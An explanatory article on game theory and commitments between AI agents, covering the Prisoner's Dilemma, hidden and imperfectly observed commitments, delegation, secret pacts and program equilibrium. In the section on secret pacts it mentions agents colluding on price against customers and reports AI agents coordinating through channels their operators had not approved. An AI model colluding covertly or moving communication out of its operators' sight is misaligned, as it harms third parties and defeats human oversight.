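# Hidden and mutual commitments between AI systems, and cooperation after a betrayal

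## The dilemma, the promise and the betrayal

Commitment between AI systems is a topic in the study of multi-agent systems, in which several pieces of software each pursue a goal and affect how well the others do. A commitment is, roughly, whatever ties a party to a course of action so that others can count on it. Researchers ask whether commitments reduce conflict between AI systems, and what happens to cooperation once one system has taken advantage of another. Most of the theory predates these systems and comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists, political scientists and biologists developed it to study firms, states and animals. Newer work applies it to language-model agents, which are large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that choose actions and send messages in an environment they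 share with others.

Agents can still come into conflict when each is loyal to its own user. An agent that serves a buyer perfectly still has to haggle with an agent that serves the seller perfectly. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by more than forty researchers, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that alignment does not protect against conflict when users want incompatible things.

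### One round and many

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested the game in early 1950 by persuading two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

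A version with software runs as follows. Agents A and B each hold half of a dataset that both their users need. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to send a carefully cleaned half (cooperate) or a sloppy one (defect). Each starts with a payoff of 1. Cleaning costs the sender 1 in computing time, and a clean half is worth 2 to whoever receives it. That gives four possible outcomes, with A's payoff written first:

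| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A 1 more in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. If B cooperates with probability p, A earns 2p on average by cooperating and 1 + 2p by defecting. Game theorists say that defection dominates. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

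The argument holds for a single round. When the same agents meet again, a defection in one round can lower the defector's payoff in later rounds, and the expected loss depends on how likely those rounds are. The continuation probability, w, is the chance that another round follows the present one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), which is ten when w is 0.9.

Suppose B cooperates until A first defects and never cooperates again after that, which is a harsh strategy and only one of many for repeated play. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 2/(1 − w). If A defects in every round, it gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating does at least as well as defecting when w is 1/2 or more. At w = 0.9, A expects 20 from cooperating and 12 from defecting. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it,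 because two agents that defect in every round are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to change.

It also matters that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, cooperating in the tenth can't earn any later cooperation, so both defect. Cooperating in the ninth then gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) adds that this reasoning leads to defection in every round only if each side knows the length, knows that the other knows it, and so on for at least as many levels as there are rounds. I think most textbook treatments leave out this condition.

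### Why rational parties end in conflict

Research on this subject defines conflict as any outcome that leaves both sides worse off than an agreement they could have reached. Hammond and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, which covers every outcome that could improve for one side without getting worse for the other. Mutual defection is a conflict under both definitions. The lone defection is less obvious. A gets 3, more than it would get in any other cell of the table, so no other combination of choices would please both agents. B has been exploited, but the two are not yet in conflict unless they can also pay each other, in which case they have jointly earned 3 when they could have earned 4. If B retaliates and the two take turns exploiting each other, they are in conflict, because each averages 1.5 a round instead of the 2 that steady cooperation would have brought.

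Political scientists have puzzled over the same waste in war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that because fighting is costly, there is nearly always a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, so a good explanation of war has to show why they fail to reach one. Suppose two agents dispute a contract worth 10. A fight costs each of them 2, and each wins half the time, so each expects 5 − 2 = 3 from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 3.

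Fearon found two main reasons why rational parties might miss such a split: private information that they have a motive to misrepresent, and an inability to commit. He also considered disputes over indivisible things, but thought this explanation less convincing because the parties can usually make side payments or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The number of reasons is not quite settled, since UC San Diego's lecture notes *The Causes of War* list four, the last being the cost of keeping the peace.

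Private information can lead to an avoidable fight. Suppose that A may hold strong evidence, which would raise its chance of winning to 80% and its expected result from a fight to 6. A would like B to believe it has this evidence whether or not it does, so B has little reason to trust A's word. B can offer 6, which both a strong and a weak A will accept, and keep 4 for certain. Or B can offer 3, which leaves B with 7 if A is weak but leads to a fight worth 0 to B if A is strong. The low offer gives B more on average if B puts the chance of a weak A above 4/7. Making that offer is then sensible, but it will sometimes lead to a fight that B would have avoided with better information. Powell calls this a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side that makes it.

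An inability to commit is a different problem, and full information does not solve it. Both sides can see that a bargain is good and that one of them would have reason to break it later. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a pure case. The players already know everything relevant, and as Dafoe and colleagues observe, better understanding or more talk would not help.

### Commitments, and who can see them

An agent makes a commitment when it restricts its own future actions, or changes its own payoffs, so that it will follow a stated course. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "hard" devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which change incentives. Agent A could use a hard device by deleting the part of its program that produces sloppy files. Or it could use a soft one by giving a deposit of 2 to a third party, who keeps the money if A defects. Defecting would then earn A 1 instead of 3, or −1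 instead of 1, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever B does. Any deposit above 1 has this effect.

A's unconditional commitment to cooperate does not solve the dilemma, because B's best reply is to defect and collect 3. A needs a conditional commitment to cooperate if and only if B does. B then gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

This is why Dafoe and colleagues sort commitments by two questions: whether one party can make the commitment alone or several must consent, and whether it depends on what others do. Taking a step that is hard to reverse is the commonest commitment that a party makes alone and without conditions; their examples include a large firm that settles on a technical standard. Conditional commitments by one party are more powerful but harder to build, probably because they bind it to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. A legal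 contract is the familiar commitment that needs several parties' consent. The categories can also turn into one another. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states each promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote, on condition that enough other states do likewise. Each promise is one-sided and conditional, and together they amount to a joint agreement. A mutual commitment between two agents has this shape: each side's commitment is known to the other and takes effect only if the other's does. (Programs that read each other's code are one way to build it.)

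For AI systems, who can see the commitment matters as much as those two questions. A's promise to match B's choice works by changing what B expects. If B does not know about the promise, B chooses as if the original table still applied and defects. A then defects too, and both get 1, so the commitment achieves nothing even though it was real. A hidden commitment is one whose existence, content or strength the other side cannot observe. It differs from a secret pact, which the partners know about and conceal only from outsiders.

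Software can make some commitments visible. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that commits to a payment by placing a smart contract, a program that carries out its own terms, on a blockchain, where the other agent can verify it. They note that the contract needs a reliable digital source for any fact it depends on, which is a problem if the deal concerns, say, the condition of a building. They also note that if a commitment is a change to the agent's own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), the user can escape it by switching the agent off.

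Visible commitments can harm the other side, because threats are commitments too. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. A greater ability to commit therefore does not necessarily reduce conflict.

Game theorists class a promise that nothing enforces as cheap talk, meaning a message that binds no one and does not itself change the payoffs, so it is not a commitment in this sense. In the dilemma, A gains 2 from B's cooperation whatever A intends to do, so A has the same reason to say "I will cooperate" whether or not it means it, and B learns nothing from the message. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT. When a sender always wants the same action from the receiver, no equilibrium has informative messages, while some overlap of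 interests can make them informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads to efficient results. Language models may keep or break their promises for reasons that the payoff table leaves out, so experimenters have to observe what they do.

### Four ways to receive a bad file

People who discuss trust between agents often do not distinguish between a defection, a mistake, a broken promise and a betrayal. The example of the two agents with the dataset can illustrate each.

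- Defection: A and B meet once, having promised nothing, and A sends a sloppy half because cleaning costs computing time. A has gained at B's expense.
- Mistake: A cleans its half properly, but a fault cuts the file short on the way. Game theorists call errors of this kind noise, and include cases where the file arrives intact and B misreads it.
- Broken promise: A promises the file by noon, discovers personal records in it, and holds it back until evening to remove them. A broke its word on purpose, though not to profit from B.
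- Betrayal: after thirty exchanges of clean files B has stopped checking, and in the thirty-first A sends a sloppy half and keeps the saving.

A betrayal is a deliberate defection against a partner who had reason, from a promise or a record of cooperation, to expect cooperation. It need not break a promise, and many broken promises are not betrayals. A's defection counts as deliberate if A could have sent the clean file but chose the other one for what A would gain. Calling it deliberate need not imply anything about a program's inner life.

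B sees only that the file is bad or late, so it can't tell whether A made a mistake or betrayed it. Chan and colleagues add that an attacker may have hijacked the agent, making it act against its own user's interests as well. B may start a conflict that neither side had reason to want if it punishes a mistake as a betrayal, but excusing a betrayal as a mistake gives A an incentive to repeat it.

### Whether software is different

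People have long dealt with these problems, but it is unclear how far their experience applies to AI systems. A survey by Hammond and colleagues lists several reasons why it might not. One agent can in principle read another's code, or test a copy of it before dealing with it, though as of early 2025 the survey reported that nobody had found a practical application for agents that establish trust by reading each other's code. Agents built on the same underlying model may also find each other easier to predict. Other differences seem less helpful. An owner can easily create and destroy agents, so a bad reputation has less effect. Agents can also act so quickly that people have less time to intervene. In the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, to which high-speed trading programs contributed, about $1 trillion of value disappeared in 15 minutes. Finally, some models seem much more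 likely than others to settle into cooperation, so a result for one may not hold for another.

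## Commitments the other side cannot see

A commitment may still be useful when the other side cannot see it clearly. If the other side knows nothing about it, the commitment cannot change their expectations, so it is hard to see how it could deter an attack or reassure a nervous partner. A's promise to match B's choice was useless for this reason when B had never heard of it. Usually, though, the other side knows something. They may have an unclear view of the commitment, know that it exists but not how strong it is, or deal with a delegate whose instructions are private. Some commitments also take effect only after an accident, when the other side's earlier expectations matter less.

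### A slightly blurred view

Models of commitment usually assume both that one party moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, pulled the two assumptions apart. In his example a leader and a follower each choose S or C (after Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who modelled competing firms). The leader's payoff comes first:

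| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, C gives the leader 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower's best answer to C is C, so each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before answering, the leader does better with S, because the follower's best answer is then S and the leader gets 5. The power to commit raises the leader's payoff by 1 and lowers the follower's by 2.

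Now suppose that the follower receives the wrong letter one time in a hundred. A follower who is sure that the leader plays S will treat a "C" message as an error and answer S. But a leader who expects S in reply to any message can switch to C and collect 6, so the leader does not play S for certain in any equilibrium. Playing C for certain is stable, because the follower then treats every "S" message as an error and answers C. An error rate of one in a million would give the same result. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

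The same reasoning can undo a commitment that would have helped both sides. In the dataset dilemma, A might install a program that matches B's choice, while B gets a slightly unreliable report on whether the program is installed. If B is already sure that the program is installed, B ignores the report and cooperates, so A can get 3 by leaving the program out and defecting. With this noise, both agents get 1 in the only equilibrium where neither randomises.

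Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion holds only if randomisation is left out. Suppose messages in Bagwell's game are wrong 1% of the time, and the leader plays S 99% of the time and C the other 1%. A "C" message is then equally likely to be a true report of C or a false report of S, so the follower expects 2.5 from either answer. If it answers S to about 49% of "C" messages and to every "S" message, the leader has no reason to change its odds either. The leader earns about 4.99, almost the full value of the commitment. With 10% errors, the corresponding equilibrium still gives it 4.875. The matching program also works again when randomisation is allowed. With 1% errors, there is an equilibrium in which A earns about 1.995 and B about 1.98.

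It is not obvious that players would reach the equilibrium with a high chance of commitment. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, used software to list the equilibria of Bagwell's game when the message is right 99% of the time, and found three. In one the leader always plays C, and in another it almost always does. The third, with a high chance of commitment, exists as long as the message is right at least three-quarters of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of why players would select it, but a leader who is indifferent between two actions must still mix them in exactly the right proportion.

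Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran a similar game with economics students in Berlin, who played for money and met a new partner each round. Leaders hid their choice in an envelope, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn decided whether the follower got the right message. Both players chose S in 69% of pairs when messages were always right, and in 74% when the error rate was 1%. An error rate of 10% made leaders cautious at first, and only seven of the twenty chose S in the opening round of a five-round session. But in a separate ten-round session, nine of the eleven leaders chose S in each of the last three rounds.

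The students didn't follow Bagwell's logic. Across the noisy sessions, followers who received an "S" message answered with C in only 16 of 212 cases. They trusted the message, and leaders learned to rely on that. Huck and Müller thought that play might settle somewhere in between if the players had more than two options. Software that reasons more strictly than students might also behave more as Bagwell predicted. *The Fragility of Commitment* supports this possibility. In many standard games, a small cost of looking at the leader's action leaves both sides with the payoffs they would have had if looking were impossible. The commitment regains its value when the players are less than fully rational, so a follower that makes occasional mistakes can be easier to commit to than a perfect reasoner.

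Theorists have found other ways for commitments to work despite noise. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that, barring coincidental payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible under perfect observation can always be approximated when the noise is small. Private information can also help, according to a short survey in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*. The likely reason is that a follower who can't predict what the leader will do has to take the message seriously.

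### Seeing part of it

Often the follower can see one part of a commitment clearly and another part not at all. An attacker may be able to watch how often a guard stands at the front gate, but not how the guard divides the remaining time between two hidden posts. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives this example of a leader with four actions:

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
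|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without any commitment, the leader plays *a*, which is its best action whatever the follower does. The follower goes right, and the leader gets 2. If the follower can learn how often the leader plays each action, the leader can commit to playing *a* and *b* half the time each. The follower is then willing to go left, and the leader averages 6.5.

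Suppose instead that the follower can tell the top pair of actions from the bottom pair, but can't distinguish the actions within a pair. A commitment to play *b* is now worthless, because the leader could always play *a* undetected and get more. The leader does best by playing *a* and *d* half the time each, while the follower also splits evenly, which gives the leader an average of 3.5. This is credible because *c* and *d* then give the leader the same payoff, so it has no reason to swap them. Any part of a commitment that the follower can't see has to be something the leader would choose anyway.

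The number of rounds the follower has observed also matters. The half-and-half commitment leaves Conitzer's follower indifferent between left and right. If it judges by 101 past rounds, there is a 50% chance that it has seen more of *a* than of *b*, in which case it goes right. The leader's average payoff over both cases falls to 3.75. A leader who plays *b* 60% of the time would earn slightly less against a follower who knew the exact probabilities, but this follower sees more of *a* only about 2% of the time, so the leader can expect about 6.3. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, proved that this kind of adjustment works more generally, and that the leader's payoff approaches the ideal one as the number of observations grows.

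### Hidden strength

The other side may see a commitment without knowing how much it would take to break it. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies this with a model of debt. An issuer offers an investor an interest rate, r. The investor puts in an amount, i, at a cost to himself of i + i²/2, and the issuer turns the money into 2i. The issuer then owes i + ri. If the issuer refuses to pay, a court gives its endowment to the investor, whatever it is worth. The issuer therefore pays only if the endowment is worth at least as much as the debt, so a larger endowment makes the commitment stronger.

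An investor who expects repayment earns ri − i²/2, which is largest when i = r. The issuer then keeps r − r², which peaks at 0.25 when r = 0.5. At that rate the debt is 0.75, so the offer is credible only if the issuer's endowment is at least 0.75. If the investor knows that the endowment is 0.24, the highest credible rate is 0.2, where the debt is exactly 0.24 and the issuer earns 0.16.

Now suppose the investor can't tell an issuer who holds 0.75 from one who holds 0.24. The strong issuer would like to offer 0.5, but so would the weak one, who could take the investment of 0.5, refuse to pay, lose only 0.24 and come away with 0.76. The offer therefore doesn't help the investor tell them apart.

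Both types of issuer might still offer 0.5, with the investor putting in less to allow for defaults. If nine issuers in ten are strong, he invests 0.35. The strong issuer pays and earns 0.175, slightly more than 0.16, while the weak one defaults and gets 0.46. Li rules out this arrangement with the Intuitive Criterion, a common rule about what people should infer from an unexpected offer. Under this rule, the investor should not attribute an offer to a type of issuer that would lose by making it, whatever he believed, if another type could gain from it.

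Suppose both types of issuer offer 0.5, and one issuer unexpectedly offers 0.34 instead. The investor would put in at most 0.34, so a weak issuer could earn no more than 0.44 and would lose by switching. A strong issuer would earn about 0.22 if the investor believed it was strong, and so would gain. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a strong issuer. All strong issuers then want to switch, so the shared offer of 0.5 cannot last. The lower offer cannot signal strength for long either, because weak issuers left with 0.16 would gain by copying it to earn 0.44. In the outcome that remains, both types offer 0.2 and earn 0.16, although the strong issuer would have earned 0.25 if the investor could have seen the endowment.

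Li proves in general that every type of issuer does as well as it would if everyone knew it to be the weakest type possible. The share of weak issuers makes no difference, even if it is one in a million, which is probably where the theorem is furthest from how people behave. The outcome is also wasteful, since in the example the investor and both types of issuer would have done better under the shared offer that the criterion rules out. In an extension of the model, there is no trade at all if a deal on the weakest type's terms is worth less to the issuer than no deal.

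Information from a rating or audit therefore helps only if it rules out the worst case. Suppose a rating agency certifies that an issuer's endowment is at least 0.56. The issuer can then offer 0.4 and earn 0.24, and it gets the same terms whether it holds 0.56 or 0.7. Li also assumes that issuers cannot prove what they hold, so the theorem would not cover software agents that could open their records to each other, perhaps only in exchange for the same access.

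The theorem covers a single contract and relies on the Intuitive Criterion. Without it, a range of equilibria remains, some of them better for strong issuers. Li acknowledges that the closest earlier papers, by Halac, by Li and Matouschek, and by Fahn and Klein, reach the opposite conclusion, that private information does affect the contract. Those papers study continuing relationships, where a party keeps its word partly to preserve the relationship. Li attributes the difference either to the repetition or to how those papers choose among equilibria. Most AI agents that deal with each other regularly would be closer to the repeated case, so the strong form of the result applies best to strangers who meet once.

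### Private instructions to a delegate

People also commit themselves by delegating. A player who gives a delegate irreversible instructions to play X has committed to X, an idea that *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. A user who gives an AI agent instructions and then leaves it to negotiate does much the same.

*Observable Contracts* (1991) proves that if the players' contracts with their delegates are common knowledge, any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another can become the only equilibrium. Private instructions don't help the leader in Bagwell's game. Suppose the leader orders a delegate to play S. A follower who can't read the orders still plays C, as it would have done anyway, and the leader gets 3. The leader would have got 4 by ordering the delegate to play C, so it does that instead. Choosing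 the instructions is then the same problem as choosing the action.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that unobserved contracts cannot commit anyone if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing a delegate, and if the delegate has the same preferences over income and effort as the employer. He thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that an employer adopts only to motivate a delegate or to share risk may also commit the delegate. For example, a salesman on commission may push for volume harder than his employer would. Rivals who know why firms pay commissions can expect this without seeing his contract.

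A small chance of being seen can also help. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found a setting where delegation regains its value if the other side has some chance of observing the contract accurately. Accuracy matters in Bagwell's game too. Suppose that the follower sees the leader's choice at least half the time, knows when it has seen it, and otherwise sees nothing. If the follower expects S, the leader gets 5 by playing S. If the leader switches to C, it gets 4 when the follower sees the switch and 6 when it doesn't, which averages 5 or less. The commitment then holds without any randomising. In this game, seeing the choice accurately half the time protects the commitment better than a constant view that is right 99% of the time.

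### Secret resolve

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) discusses a hidden commitment that is supposed to deter attacks. Each new British prime minister writes secret letters to the commanders of the country's submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. The letters may order retaliation, and that possibility alone should discourage an attacker. If an unanswered attack is worth 1 to the attacker and an answered one is worth −99, a chance of retaliation above 1% is enough to deter the attack.

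The letters are less of an exception than they seem, because the attacker knows they exist, and this knowledge deters it. A letter that forbids retaliation deters as well as one that orders it. The deterrent also depends on the attacker being unsure how the prime minister reasons. Retaliation would achieve nothing by the time a commander opened the letter, and an attacker who was certain that every prime minister would forbid it for that reason would have nothing to fear.

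A commitment to retaliate cannot deter a side that doesn't suspect it, and carrying it out can leave both sides worse off. Suppose A has privately decided never to cooperate again after a single defection, while B believes that A will overlook the first one. If the probability of another round is always 0.9, B expects a total payoff of 21 from defecting once and cooperating afterwards, against 20 from cooperating throughout. So B defects, A retaliates, and both defect from then on, which leaves B with an expected total of 12 and A with 9. If B had known about A's commitment, it would have cooperated, and each could have expected 20.

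Secrecy does have one advantage for the side that plans to retaliate. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy who can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. A prime minister who orders retaliation would then bring on the attack the letter was meant to prevent. If the letters are secret, the enemy can't make its attack depend on what they say.

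A secret resolve to forgive once can preserve cooperation without changing what B expects. Suppose that B copies whatever A did in the previous round and expects A to do the same. B's best alternative to steady cooperation is to defect once, accept A's defection in return and then go back to cooperating. That is worth 19.2 to B, compared with 20 for steady cooperation, so B has no reason to defect. Then a fault ruins one of B's files. If A responds with a bad file, B responds with another, and the two keep alternating, each earning an average of 1.5 a round. But if A has privately decided to forgive the first bad file, it sends a clean one, so B has no reason to retaliate and both go on earning 2 a round.

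A is better off keeping this resolve secret. If B knew that A would forgive the first defection, B would defect once, because doing so would be worth 21. If B is unsure, it does better by cooperating as long as it thinks the chance of forgiveness is below 4/9.

These figures come from a calculation about two simple strategies, and real agents might guess more than B does here. Once the bad file has arrived, forgiving it is in A's own interest, so a partner that reasons well, or runs on the same underlying model as A, may expect forgiveness without being told. The secret also lasts only until A first forgives, because B then sees that A didn't retaliate. Even so, a hidden commitment can reduce conflict by limiting the damage from a mistake, though not by influencing a choice that the other side makes beforehand.

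### Pacts that only outsiders cannot see

The partners to a secret pact know its terms, so it can change how they behave towards each other just as a public pact would. For example, two agents that sell the same service could secretly agree on a price. This would reduce conflict between them by avoiding a price war that would leave both worse off, but their customers would pay higher prices.

Landis and Schwartzbach describe a case of this from their earlier work on blockchains, where users pay a "miner" to include their transactions in the next block. The first user can commit to a strategy that gets its own transaction in for free and leaves the others to enter a lottery for the remaining space. Every user gains and the miner loses. Everyone can see these commitments, since smart contracts are usually public. An outsider is worse off when commitments are secret, because it can't protect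 itself against a pact it doesn't know about. A buyer who receives two offers of 9 may assume that is the going price, but would look for a third offer if it knew the sellers had agreed on it. In 2026 investigators reported AI agents coordinating through channels their operators had not approved.

Whether partners hide a pact can be a clue to its purpose. A defensive alliance benefits from publicity because it cannot deter an attacker who does not know about it. Partners have more reason to keep a pact secret when outsiders would resist it if they knew, although some may only want to avoid provoking a rival.

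## Mutual commitments that depend on each other

Agents that can see each other's commitments still have to make commitments that together determine what each agent does. Suppose agents A and B in the dataset dilemma both promise to match whatever the other does. They keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. If A promises to match B and B promises to do the opposite of A, no pair of actions keeps both promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each offer a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. The shops can't both keep this promise, because each shop's price would have to be $50 lower than the other's.

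The problem arises when each action depends on the other. A promise can instead depend on the text of the other promise, which exists before anyone acts. For example, a shop that promises to match the price printed in its rival's advertisement has a definite price, whatever the rival prints.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004) applied this idea to software in *Program Equilibrium*, building on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

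If A and B both do this, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each agent gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing its program, so the two are in what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. They meet only once, so the result doesn't rely on later rounds. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to work by McAfee in 1984, before Tennenholtz's paper.

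Testing whether two programs are identical is fragile because it is much stricter than necessary. If B's programmer renames a variable, the programs will defect against each other even though they follow the same rule. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, observe that this could happen whenever someone from a different community writes a slightly different version. More robust programs try to predict what the other program will do.

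A program can commit to cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one such program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which looks for a proof below some maximum length. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each has to prove that the other finds a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. A proof that the two copies cooperate would make them cooperate, because each would find it, so the proof exists.

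By the same logic, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, although the program sounds more generous. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. A proof that both copies defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists, and both copies defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

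Large neural networks are the systems that matter most here, but Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about their output. Running the other program is much easier than proving something about it, but two programs that each run the other to determine its action will never finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for treating a program that never finishes as a defector. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the endless loop with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

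Suppose ε is 1%. When two copies meet, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on for 99 simulations on average, until one of them cooperates without running another simulation. Every program further up the chain copies that cooperation, so both agents get 2. If one agent's program always defected instead, the other's would cooperate only 1% of the time, and the defector would earn 1.02 on average. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. In his program, the earlier rounds take place in simulation.

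With three players, each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they stop at the same depth. They also proved that without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can't reach every outcome that programs that compare each other's text can.

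In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents submitted Python programs that took the opponent's source code as input. Some of the programs parsed that code and adapted to it.

Since mutual defection is still an equilibrium, it also matters which equilibrium the players reach. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which the more successful programs spread. Every population ended in full cooperation. This result assumes an outcome for two pairings of programs that nobody has proved, but under the opposite assumption 95.9% of populations still cooperated fully. The researchers chose the eight programs themselves, so the result is only weak evidence about the software that rival firms would submit.

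### Which bargains are possible

Conditional commitments can support much more than mutual cooperation in one game. Kalai and colleagues show how much with a game in which two players want the same prize:

| | B fights | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| A gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both fight and get 2. Their combined payoff would be higher if only one of them fought, but neither wants to be the one who gives way. If each randomises separately, the best they can do on equal terms is 3.125 each, because sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. A shared lottery to decide who gives way would let them average 5 each.

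They can hold this lottery without a referee. Each player submits a device that specifies a lottery, a fallback action, and a random number between 0 and 1. If both devices specify the same lottery, the computer adds the two numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the result to pick the winner. A player can't influence the draw by choosing its own number, because the other player's number is random. If the devices specify different lotteries, both players take their fallback action, which here is to fight.

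Kalai and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Let v₁ be the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1:

v₁ = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the players' strategies, which may be random, and u₁ is player 1's payoff. Define v₂ in the same way for player 2. Each player i chooses a device dᵢ from a set Dᵢ, and a rule R turns the two devices into a pair of actions, so player i gets uᵢ(R(d₁, d₂)). For every two-player game with finitely many actions, there are sets D₁ and D₂ and a rule R such that, for any lottery γ over pairs of actions with

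u₁(γ) ≥ v₁ and u₂(γ) ≥ v₂,

some equilibrium of the game with devices gives the players exactly u₁(γ) and u₂(γ). In words, the players can reach any combination of payoffs that the game allows, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against the other's harshest punishment. The devices are also voluntary, since each player can still choose an ordinary action and commit to nothing. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games that was common knowledge before anyone published it.

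The theorem covers unfair bargains as well as fair ones. In the fighting game, it covers 5 each, 8 for A and 2 for B, and even the original 2 each. In the dataset dilemma, where each agent can secure 1, it covers a deal in which B always cooperates and A defects half the time, which gives A 2.5 and B 1. The players also have to choose the same bargain. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with many possible contracts, none of which takes effect unless both sign it, and expect that even non-binding talk beforehand would usually solve this problem. That seems right when the two sides have time and want roughly the same thing.

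### Disclosure on conditions

Private information can still cause a war between parties that can commit. As in the earlier dispute over a contract, a defender who can't tell a strong challenger from a weak one has to choose between a safe offer and a risky one. Suppose the prize is 10, war costs each side 1, and the challenger is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong challenger has an 80% chance of winning and an expected 7 from war, while a weak one has a 40% chance and an expected 3.

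An offer of 7 avoids war and leaves the defender with 3. An offer of 3 leaves the defender with 7 if the challenger is weak, but leads to war and leaves the defender with only 1 if the challenger is strong. The low offer leaves the defender with 4 on average, so the defender makes it, and war follows half the time.

Now suppose that the challenger can prove its strength, and does so on condition that the defender pays it 0.5 more than it expects from war. The defender then pays 7.5 to a strong challenger and 3.5 to a weak one, and nobody fights:

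| | Strong challenger | Weak challenger | Defender, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender offers 3 | 7, after a war | 3 | 4 |
| Defender offers 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Conditional disclosure | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Both types of challenger do better than under the low offer, and so does the defender on average. The defender has to commit before it learns the challenger's type, because once it knows the challenger is weak, it would rather offer 3 than 3.5.

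The challenger could also prove its strength without asking for anything. The defender would then offer exactly 7 or 3, depending on that strength, which would prevent the war but give the challenger no reason to cooperate. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where the challenger would have a reason to refuse to prove its strength. Inspectors who assess a country's army also discover its weak point, which the other side can then attack. If such an attack would reduce the challenger's payoff by 2, a strong challenger that allowed an inspection without conditions would end up with 7 − 2 = 5, so it would rather fight. It would agree to an inspection if the defender first committed to give it 7.5 and not attack the weak point.

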